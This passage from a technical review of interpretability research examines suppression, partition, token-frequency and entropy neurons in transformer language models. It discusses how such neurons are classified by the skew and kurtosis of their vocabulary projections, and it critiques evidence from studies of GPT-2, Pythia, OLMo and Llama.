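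The two sides are equal only if $x_t^2 - s x_t - 1 = 0$ for every token. That quadratic has two solutions, so equality means that the projection takes exactly two values. The kurtosis minus the squared skew is therefore 1 only when the projection splits the vocabulary into two groups, whatever their sizes. A neuron that lowers 30 percent of the vocabulary and raises the rest has a skew of −0.87 and a kurtosis of 1.76, which gives a difference of 1. The clean suppression neuron also gives 1, and its large negative skew shows that the lowered group is tiny. The neuron with 175 tokens on each side has three groups and gives 144.

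With noise, the difference rises above 1. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives a minimum difference of 189/125, or 1.512, for a distribution with a single peak, so a lower value means the distribution has more than one peak.

A difference below 1.512 is good evidence of a split, but the test is so strict that a higher value is hardly evidence against one. For example, if the vocabulary is divided into two equal halves, each with normally distributed noise, a histogram shows two humps once their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The difference falls below 1.512 only when the centres are about five standard deviations apart.

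### Published cut-offs

Gurnee and colleagues divide neurons at a kurtosis of 10 when they plot skew in GPT-2 medium and Pythia. They don't present this threshold as a formal test for prediction or suppression neurons. Elsewhere they give the kurtosis of a normal distribution as about 3, so the 10 is presumably ordinary rather than excess kurtosis.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sets its cut-offs for OLMo-7B differently, starting from a target of 1,000 partition neurons. It takes the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance in their cosines, which puts the variance cut-off at 0.0007. It then sets the kurtosis cut-off high enough that no partition neuron also counts as a prediction or suppression neuron. This cut-off is an excess kurtosis of 230.9736, or about 234 on the ordinary scale. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 1,319 count as prediction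 neurons and 410 as suppression neurons, together about 0.5 percent.

These procedures produce very different classes. The table shows how far a neuron would have to lower a group of tokens to pass each kurtosis cut-off, measured in standard deviations of a normally distributed background, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Tokens lowered | Kurtosis above 10 | Excess kurtosis above 231 |
|---|---|---|
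| 1 | 24.5 | 60 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 31 |
| 350 | 6.5 | never |
| 2,000 | 6.1 | never |
| 5,000 | never | never |

"Never" means that even a neuron with no background noise would fail. A clean suppression neuron can lower the logits of up to 4,220 tokens, 8.4 percent of the vocabulary, and have a kurtosis above 10. For the OLMo-7B cut-off, the limit is 212 tokens, so a clean neuron that suppresses 350 year tokens would fail, while one that responds to a single odd token could pass.

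So the lower cut-off admits neurons with broad categories of tokens, but also neurons whose tails come more from one or two stray tokens than from any group. The higher cut-off mostly selects neurons with very small sets of tokens. It seems a reasonable way to find clear examples for case studies, which is how the OLMo-7B work uses it, but it's a poor way to estimate how many suppression neurons a model has.

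The OLMo-7B cut-off also ignores the size of the skew and selects neurons by kurtosis alone, because preliminary experiments had shown that absolute skew and kurtosis were highly correlated. Pearson's inequality explains part of that correlation, since a large skew forces the kurtosis to be large, but a large kurtosis doesn't require a large skew. For example, a neuron that raises 100 tokens and lowers 100 others equally has a skew of zero but an excess kurtosis of 248, so it passes. For neurons that pass, the sign of the skew, combined with a correction for gated neurons, determines whether they count as prediction or suppression neurons.

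Under the variance cut-off, a neuron can count as a partition neuron even if it lowers the logits of only a small group of tokens. For example, a neuron that has a cosine of −0.4 with 221 tokens and zero with the other 99.6 percent of the vocabulary has a variance just above 0.0007, which is enough to qualify, and an excess kurtosis of 222. The kurtosis cut-off had to be as high as 231 to keep the classes apart, so at least some of the 1,000 partition neurons probably have similarly heavy tails.

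A variance cut-off also does not carry over to other models. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This average is 0.00024 in OLMo-7B (d = 4,096), about a third of the cut-off. In GPT-2 medium (d = 1,024) it is 0.00098, so a typical random direction would qualify as a partition neuron.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the rule of high kurtosis and positive or negative skew to the raw product in 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, without giving a threshold for "high". In Microsoft's Phi models, they found nearly 15 percent prediction neurons and 25 percent suppression neurons per layer, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Phi may really have more of these neurons, but the raw product also depends on the lengths of the token vectors, so the gap could come from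 a difference in the unembedding. Ruling that out would require comparing the cosines.

### Which tokens move

No choice of cut-off can make these statistics measure meaning. Shuffle the values of a projection among the tokens, and the variance, skew and kurtosis all stay exactly the same. A neuron that lowers 350 years and a neuron that lowers 350 tokens drawn at random both have a skew of −11.9 and a kurtosis of 142. In clean cases the moments say roughly how many tokens move and on which side, but whether those tokens belong together is a separate question. (Avrahamy and colleagues argue that high kurtosis nevertheless tends to accompany a single concept in trained models, which is a claim about what training produces.)

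Answering it requires information about the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, many of them based on properties such as whether a token contains a digit or consists of capital letters. Applied to a projection, a test measures how much of the variance disappears when the tokens are divided by that property:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{without}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{with}}}{\sigma^2}$$

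Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, and the two variances in the numerator are for tokens without it and tokens with it. For the clean year neuron, the label "year" scores 1, while a random set of 350 tokens would score about 0.00002 on average.

The test also works on the noisy neuron whose kurtosis was only 3.5. Dividing its tokens into years and everything else removes 5.9 percent of the variance, almost 3,000 times what a random set of the same size would remove. However, someone has to think of the right property first, so a neuron that suppresses a group nobody has thought to test for will score close to zero on every property tested.

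## Suppression neurons in late layers

Gurnee and colleagues came across suppression neurons while studying whether models trained from different random initial weights learn the same neurons. They expected neurons that recur across models to be more likely to represent a single concept, which would make them a good place to start interpreting.

### Neurons that recur across models

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran all five on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

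With 98,304 candidates per model, the best match can look good by chance. To get a baseline, they repeated the search on random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the gap between the two results, averaged over the four other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_m \left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) exceeded this threshold. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model, but 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small.

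Universal neurons also had large weights, which weight decay penalizes, and strongly negative input biases, so they were usually inactive and occasionally very active. Their best matches in the other models tended to be at a similar depth.

Gurnee and colleagues first ran their automated tests on these neurons' activations to find which text makes each neuron fire. They then ran the tests on the vocabulary projections to find which tokens' logits each neuron raises or lowers.

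In the later layers, almost all universal neurons were prediction neurons, suppression neurons or partition neurons (which split the vocabulary in two). One suppression neuron lowers the logits of open parentheses, and another lowers those of the years from 1700 to 2050. A prediction neuron raises the logits of the same year tokens. Other neurons in this family act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers.

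The sign of these projections is easy to interpret in GPT-2 because a GeLU activation never falls below about −0.17. At an activation of 3, the year suppressor lowers the logits of year tokens about 18 times as much as it raises them at its most negative activation.

### Where they sit in the model

The search for recurring neurons covers only a small part of the model, so Gurnee and colleagues also calculated the skew and kurtosis of the projection for every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the model, but at the very end there is an abrupt shift and suppression neurons far outnumber them. The pattern is very similar in all five models, so it isn't due to one random seed.

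The late suppression neurons in GPT-2 could still have been a side effect of its tied embeddings. With tying, whatever remains of the current token's embedding in the residual stream raises that token's own logit, which makes a repeat more likely. Something in a tied model has to counteract this, and the late suppression neurons might do only that.

Gurnee and colleagues checked five untied Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern. Tying therefore can't be the main cause, although it may still add to the number of suppression neurons in GPT-2.

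Later studies found a similar order. Lad and colleagues examined 11 models and found that prediction neurons are most common about 85 percent of the way through the model and then decline, while suppression neurons are most common in the final layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* also reports both kinds in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

In most of the looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, suppression neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once. The exception is Ouro, which has them inside the repeated block, so its first layers must convert token predictions back into a more useful form at the start of each new pass.

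These studies all classify neurons from the weights. They agree on where output vectors of this shape occur, but the classification can't show what the neurons contribute to the model's predictions.

### Why lower a token that is about to appear?

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set whose logits they lower. For example, the year suppressor is especially active just before a year such as 1970.

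A neuron like this can still improve the model. Suppose that in some kind of sentence the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 0.9, but a year follows only 70 percent of the time. Lowering the logits of all years by 1.35 reduces their total probability to 0.7. The table shows the effect on the loss, in nats. It includes only the loss from predicting whether a year comes next, because the shift doesn't change the relative probabilities among years or among other tokens.

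| What comes next | How often | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70% | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Something else | 30% | 2.303 | 1.204 |
| Average | | 0.765 | 0.611 |

In this example, the neuron makes the right answer less likely in seven cases out of ten, but it still lowers the model's average loss because confident mistakes add so much to it.

But the firing pattern doesn't show that the model is overconfident in this way, or even that a year usually follows when the neuron fires. If one token in 1,000 is a year, and the neuron fires before 60 percent of years and 1 percent of other tokens, a year follows only about 6 percent of the neuron's firings.

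### The ensemble hypothesis

Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model uses many imperfect neurons together to estimate whether, say, a year comes next. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model has several neurons for the same class of tokens, and some raise the class while others lower it.
2. The suppression neurons fire when a token from the class is plausible but not certain.
3. The neurons' errors are partly independent of one another.
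4. Adding up their effects cancels some of these errors, which makes the final probability more robust and better calibrated.

The evidence that a class has several neurons comes from the weights and is solid for the classes shown. The paper doesn't report how many classes have such a group.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest as an intuition that suppression neurons fire when the model is uncertain, but the evidence is only correlational. They sorted activations by which token came next, not by how confident the model was. A neuron that fires whenever a year is likely, including when the model is certain that a year comes next, would produce the same data.

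They didn't measure whether the errors are independent, and the hypothesis depends heavily on this. If each of $n$ neurons has an error with variance $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With ten neurons and independent errors, the variance falls to 10 percent of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 55 percent, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 50 percent. These neurons all read the same residual stream, so some shared error seems likely.

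Universal neurons often seem to have duplicates, but when Gurnee and colleagues compared their weights, they found very few exact copies. This is some indirect evidence against one rival explanation, that weight decay favours spreading work across neurons. Weight decay does so because one output vector of length 2 incurs a penalty of 4, while two identical vectors of length 1 have the same combined effect and incur a penalty of 2. But the lack of copies fits another explanation just as well, that the neurons share one common feature and each also responds to different rare ones. Neurons with different weights can also still make the same mistakes.

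As for the last premise, the architecture guarantees that the effects add up in the residual stream. The claim that suppression neurons make the sum better calibrated is causal, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't test it. They intervened on entropy neurons and on neurons that switch attention heads off, but they didn't ablate suppression neurons.

The hypothesis also needs to explain why the model would raise the logits of years in one layer and lower them in the next, when it could raise them less in the first place. The reason may be that a neuron in the last layer can read what earlier layers have written, so it can correct an overshoot that they couldn't detect. If this is right, late suppression should depend on how strongly the model is already predicting a token.

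### Residual sharpening

Lad and colleagues treat the increase in suppression neurons as the sign of a separate final stage of processing, which they call residual sharpening. In their account, a model first combines tokens into words and names, then builds features, then turns these into predictions, and finally cleans them up. They suggest that suppression neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, lower the logits of tokens that don't fit, or adjust the model's confidence.

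If the last layers mainly remove unsuitable candidates, the prediction should become more concentrated and its entropy should fall. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer, on a corpus of one million tokens, and found that in some Pythia models the entropy rises at the end. They interpret this as the model reducing its overconfidence. That would fit the calibration hypothesis, but it makes "sharpening" a poor name for what happens in those models. Everything else in the last layers, including attention and entropy neurons, also affects the entropy, so the rise can't be attributed to suppression neurons specifically.

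They also tested the stages by deleting layers or swapping neighbouring ones. Models kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy under most of these changes, but swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions. GPT-2 largely kept its predictions after the same swap, even though its last layers are also full of suppression neurons. A whole layer contains thousands of neurons and several attention heads, so this experiment is weak evidence about any one type of neuron.

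Lad and colleagues collected 24-token contexts, half of which were followed by "ing", and trained linear classifiers to predict whether "ing" came next from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons, and classifiers that combined several neurons did better than any single-neuron classifier. Some combinations beat the model's top-1 accuracy, although the classifiers only had to choose between two options, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

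This supports part of the ensemble hypothesis, because it shows that the neurons carry partly different information about the same outcome. It doesn't show that the model combines that information well.

### An attention head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives much more extensive evidence for one attention head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, so "war" becomes more likely.

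They tested each step on the weights. For 84.7 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7 percent, when the model is predicting the token, the head attends more to it than to any other.

They then removed everything the head does except for copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect on ordinary web text remained:

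$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the original model's predictions. For $D_{\text{removed}}$ they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average, and for $D_{\text{kept}}$ they left copy suppression in place. The result was 76.9 percent. In a sample of the predictions where the head helped most, 80 percent were cases of copy suppression.

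For this head, McDougall and colleagues identified the trigger, the effect on the logits and the benefit to the loss. For suppression neurons, there is only a projection and a correlation. The head can also suppress almost any token that appears in the context, while a neuron always acts on the same set of tokens.

McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration and found that this head stood out from others for raising the entropy of the predictions and reducing the model's overconfidence. (They add that removing it would make the model underconfident, but this is probably a slip, since the measurement implies the opposite.) They warn that better calibration could be a side effect, because the head may have formed to undo naive copying or to stop a model with tied embeddings from repeating the current token. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, which doesn't tie its embeddings,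 so tying can't be the whole explanation.

Evidence from training supports the idea that suppression develops in response to copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks how Pythia models learn to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Early in training, the models give the repeated name a higher probability. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at choosing between the two names drops to 31.7 percent, even as its general language modelling keeps improving.

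At that point the model already has heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from other prompts, the logits shifted towards the right answer in all four models they tested, by 0.18 to 0.80. The head that later suppresses the repeated name still gives that name less than 1 percent of its attention. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early models recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that training eventually brings.

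Promotion came before correction here. The same kind of study could show whether year suppressors develop after the neurons that raise year logits, which would support the idea that the suppressors correct an overshoot.

### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole MLP layers near the end of a model also lower the leading token's logit, and that the amount depends on how strongly earlier layers promote the token. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays.

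They measured each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the leading token's centred logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and the later layers are recomputed. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

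Removing an attention layer lowered the leading token's logit, but two responses in later layers partly restored it. A later attention layer sometimes took over the removed layer's function, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the leading token's logit now lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers.

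Suppose an attention layer raises a token's logit by 3, and a later MLP layer lowers it by 2.1 in response. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP layer's reduction, so the logit falls by only 0.9. No other component has replaced the missing layer, even though the small drop looks like repair.

A correction mechanism should depend on earlier predictions in this way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons could explain this behavior, and their position in the model is consistent with that. But McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers on factual prompts, not individual neurons. An MLP layer could also lower the leading token's logit through small contributions from many neurons with unremarkable projections.

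Copy suppression is another cause of self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation, because they had less to suppress. Other heads compensated by starting to copy names.

Suppressing components can also compensate for one another. If one suppressing head stops lowering a token's logit, the token remains a strong prediction and another head lowers it instead. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this compensation accounts for up to half of the indirect effect on the loss of the main head they studied. Suppression neurons in neighbouring layers could compensate in the same way, so removing one might change little even if the group has a large effect.

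Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This is probably a separate mechanism from late-layer suppression neurons, because it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model and absent in GPT-2 and Phi, which both have many late suppression neurons.

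### Do late layers suppress correct answers?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that language models miscount letters because late suppression goes wrong. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions like how many times "p" occurs in "apple". Each model answered 10,000 questions, split evenly among those with correct answers of 1, 2 and 3, and most did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing.

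However, linear classifiers could recover the right count from the internal state at the end of the word with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy was lower in the Qwen model examined, but often still well above chance.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to see where the models went wrong. After each component they measured

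$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{the correct answer})$$

on about 100 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. They treat an increase in this gap as suppression of the correct answer.

| Component | Increase in Qwen2.5-3B | Increase in Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
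| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. But the measure can't distinguish suppressing the correct answer from promoting a wrong one. Suppose the wrong answer "1" has a probability of 0.40 and the correct answer "2" has 0.35. A layer that only raises the logit of "1" by 1 widens the gap from 5 to 44 percentage points. By this measure, the layer strongly suppresses the correct answer, even though it leaves that answer's logit unchanged.

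Promotion seems at least as likely, because Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost everything. The choice of questions adds to the problem, because when a model ends up with the wrong answer, a gap between the wrong and correct answers must appear at some layer, and the layers that settle the output are an obvious place. Comparing the correct answer's centred logit before and after the last MLP would help distinguish the two explanations.

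Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another, gave some support for real suppression. Restoring the output of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. This result is about an attention head, though, so it doesn't show whether MLP neurons do the same.

Other work from 2026 mostly finds that late MLP layers promote tokens. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces wrong counts to a single MLP layer, 85 to 93 percent of the way through the model, that promotes the wrong number. In one case, removing such a layer changed the wrong answer from 8 to 16 at higher counts, and the correct answer never appeared. In another, the output moved towards the correct answer at every count.

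*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) began with the conjecture that late MLP layers suppress the correct answer. Patching the layers' outputs refuted this. No single MLP layer had a negative effect of the expected size, and several middle-to-late layers promoted the answer.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete a sentence without using the most obvious word, a task where suppression would be useful. On prompts where the model strongly favoured that word, the last MLP layer raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 when the model failed and by 9.7 when it succeeded. Attention in the same layer lowered the logit by 0.8 when the model failed and by 1.2 when it succeeded. So the MLP layer worked against the instruction in both cases, and attention offset only a small part of its effect.

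These results are consistent with the neuron counts. A layer may contain hundreds of suppression neurons and still raise a particular token, because most of those neurons act on other tokens or aren't active. But the results show that suppression isn't necessarily the main effect of the last layers, even if they contain many suppression neurons.

### Ablation tests

Testing the ensemble hypothesis means removing suppression neurons and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. The closest ablation studies from 2025 and 2026 remove something other than suppression neurons.

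Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, set the outputs of universal neurons to zero in five GPT-2 small models, at three points in training. Removing these neurons, about 5 percent of the total, changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss. Removing the non-universal neurons had little effect. If that means all of the other 95 percent, the result is surprising and would be worth replicating.

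Nandan and colleagues didn't separate the universal neurons by type. When they removed these neurons one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect. Late suppression neurons therefore can't account for most of the damage, and their contribution remains unknown.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) shows why it matters to remove components together, using cases where a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign in a mathematical answer. No single attention head changed the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.46 logits, and outside Llama no single MLP layer changed it by more than 0.63. Removing a set of late MLP layers cut the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models, a larger reduction than 40 random sets of layers produced. If suppression neurons work as an ensemble, removing them one at a time could also miss their effect.

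A good model for the missing experiment is a test on a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes neurons in the transformer's final layer that raise the correct digit's logit when a cell has only one possible value. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, replacing the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66, so the neurons were specific to their own cell.

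One could test the ensemble hypothesis on year suppressors by removing all the last-layer neurons that lower the logits of years, at positions where the model considers a year anywhere from unlikely to almost certain. Neurons that lower the logits of parentheses would serve as a control, since removing them should leave the odds between years and most other tokens nearly unchanged. Removing active year suppressors should raise the total probability of years by arithmetic alone, so the test should compare that probability with how often a year actually comes next. If the neurons improve calibration, the model without them should predict years too often, and its loss should rise. If its predictions match the true frequency just as well without them, the ensemble hypothesis is wrong about what these neurons do.

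## Neurons that split or tilt the whole vocabulary

A year suppressor changes the logits of fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's tokens. Some other late-layer neurons change the logits of nearly the whole vocabulary, and their ten highest tokens reveal little about what they do.

### Partition neurons

A partition neuron divides the vocabulary into two large groups, raising the logits of one and lowering those of the other. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium that raises the logits of tokens beginning with a space and lowers the rest.

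A suppression neuron also separates two groups of tokens, but one of them is tiny. Without background noise, an even split of the vocabulary has 36 times the variance of an equally large shift in 350 year tokens. The even split also has much lower kurtosis. Kurtosis is below that of a normal distribution when the smaller group makes up more than 21 percent of the vocabulary, and above 10 when it makes up less than 8.4 percent. Between these two sizes, neither "suppression neuron" nor "partition neuron" fits well. A few extreme tokens can also produce high variance, so low kurtosis is a useful second condition for a partition neuron.

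GPT-2's tokenizer attaches a space to the word after it. After "play", the token " with" starts a new word, while "ing" continues the old one. The neuron therefore helps decide whether a new word starts. (The match isn't perfect: punctuation usually has no leading space, and neither does a word that follows an opening quotation mark or a line break.)

Let $P$ be the total probability of tokens with a leading space, and suppose the neuron's values for the two groups differ by $g$, with no variation inside a group. At activation $a$, the odds of a leading space become

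$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P}\,e^{a g}$$

With $ag = 2$, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.88. The neuron doesn't change the odds within each group, so if " with" was three times as likely as " for", it still is.

In large Llama models, the unembedding has a similar division. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora et al., 2026) plots the token vectors of Llama 3.1 along the two directions in which they vary most. In the 8B, 70B and 405B models, the tokens form two arms, one for tokens with a leading space and one for the rest. In the 8B model, " house" and "house" lie on opposite arms. This geometry lets a single output vector easily separate the two groups. Liu and colleagues call the observation preliminary, and they didn't examine GPT-2.

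### Naming the dividing line

The best name for a partition neuron is the property that separates its two groups of tokens. The top ten tokens are a poor basis for a name, because thousands of tokens get about the same push. If a group has 20,000 tokens with normally distributed values, the top ten are those more than about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Incidental differences, such as the length of the token vectors, can determine which tokens these are. If several happened to be cities, a reader could mistake a word-boundary neuron for one about places.

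Looking at both ends of the list helps, since the tokens at the top would begin with a space and those at the bottom wouldn't. A random sample from each side is better because it also includes ordinary members of the groups. The variance test from the year example can also be used to check a proposed dividing line. If the two groups are equally large, with mean values of +1 and −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the right line explains 80 percent of the variance.

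Which group counts as "promoted" depends on the choice of zero point and the sign of the activation, but the dividing line between the groups stays the same. In GPT-2, this neuron mainly shifts probability towards tokens with leading spaces. In a gated model, a neuron with the same projection could shift probability just as strongly away from them.

### Token-frequency neurons

A neuron can also move the whole vocabulary without dividing it in two. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ and $k$ is the neuron's strength, an ideal neuron of this kind changes the probabilities to

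$$p'_t \propto p_t\, f_t^{\,ak}$$

With $ak = 0.1$, the odds of the more common of two tokens relative to the other double if it is 1,000 times as frequent, and quadruple if it is a million times as frequent. The effect changes gradually from rare to common tokens, with no natural cutoff. Plotting the projection against log frequency would show it as a slope.

When the context gives few clues, it is sensible to guess based on token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues studied the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training text is public, and found that the model's predictions tend to be closer to the token frequency distribution when it is less confident.

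To find the neurons responsible, they replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then did the same while holding constant the logits' component along the log token frequencies. If the change in loss is smaller the second time, part of the neuron's effect came from changing that component. For a small set of neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, this part was about 60 percent of the effect. Removing such neurons from the Pythia models also changed the distance between the predictions and the token frequency distribution, about as much as removing some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons affected this distance much more than these neurons did.

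One of these neurons shows how misleading the sign of a projection can be. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones, so one would expect it to move predictions away from the frequency distribution. In fact, it brings them closer. For a weak activation, the KL divergence $D$ of the model's prediction from the frequency distribution changes by

$$\Delta D \approx a\left(\sum_t p_t z_t - \sum_t f_t z_t\right)$$

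For a neuron that lowers common tokens, this is negative whenever the prediction is already more skewed towards common tokens than the text is. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing each probability by the token's frequency and rescaling gives 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10, which is much closer to the frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards common tokens by more than their frequency would justify.

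### A constant push towards common tokens

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found a similar bias in the top predictions of Pythia 12B. They traced it largely to 36 of the 5,120 dimensions of the final residual stream, which have extreme values on most inputs. Setting these dimensions to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percent.

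The effect of these dimensions hardly depends on context. Even when the model predicts " States", they add about 5 to the logit of " the", but the other dimensions outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues found dimensions that favour frequent tokens in five of the eight models they studied. In such a model, a neuron that lowers the logits of common tokens could be useful because it offsets this effect where it is too strong for the context. Whether token-frequency neurons do this is an open question, and Macocco and colleagues leave the link between the two mechanisms to future work.

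Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency gradient in the unembedding instead. They used least squares to find the vector $d$ whose projection $W_U d$ best matches the log frequencies of the most common 70 percent of tokens. In 14 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, this projection explained 75 to 92 percent of the variance in those log frequencies. They argue that a neuron affects the model's reliance on token frequency exactly to the extent that its output vector has a component along $d$. That seems too strong, because two vectors at right angles in the residual stream can still have correlated projections onto the vocabulary. A neuron can therefore tilt the vocabulary by frequency without any component along $d$.

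They also changed the amount of $d$ in the final state of Llama-3.2-3B on 200 Wikipedia passages. Increasing it moved the predictions closer to the frequency distribution and decreasing it moved them away, while random directions made almost no difference. This is the opposite of what neuron 417 does in Pythia 410M. By the formula above, Llama's predictions at these positions must have favoured common tokens less than the reference text did. So a frequency slope in a projection shows which tokens gain relative to others, but the model's existing bias also affects whether the prediction moves towards the frequency distribution.

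Such a tilt can change the model's answer. In one arithmetic problem, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B wrote "There are 4 friends", continued with a comma, and then left the host out of its count. Reducing the component along $d$ to 65 percent made " invited" more likely than the comma, and the model counted correctly. Over 1,536 problems, the same reduction raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.4 percent. The evidence for a general benefit is weak, though. Liu and colleagues chose the best strength for each model after seeing the results, and the improvement was statistically significant in only two of nine models.

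### Entropy neurons

Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has the lowest-variance vocabulary projection of any neuron in the model, so it hardly changes the logits directly. But it also has the 15th-largest weights despite weight decay, so it is probably useful. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it acts through the final normalisation to control the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain.

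Stolfo and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small. This splits the 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and shows how strongly the unembedding passes each one on to the logits. The strength drops to nearly zero after about the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where even a very long vector has almost no direct effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

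Such a space in the unembedding is surprising, because the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 and doesn't have to discard any. Dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, may contribute. In a comparison of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest.

An entropy neuron works in three steps:

1. It adds a long vector in the null space to the residual stream.
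2. The standard deviation of the residual stream increases.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by this larger number, including the part that determines the logits, so the logits move closer together.

If $n$ is the part of the residual stream already in the null space and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of dimensions, the standard deviation changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ according to

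$$\sigma'^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{2a\,(n \cdot w_{out}) + a^2 \lVert w_{out} \rVert^2}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

and every logit is multiplied by $\sigma/\sigma'$, apart from a constant bias. Suppose the neuron adds a vector that is as long as the existing residual stream and at right angles to it. The logits then shrink to 71 percent of their size. A token that led another by 4 now leads by 2.8, so it goes from 55 times as likely to 17 times as likely, but it stays ahead.

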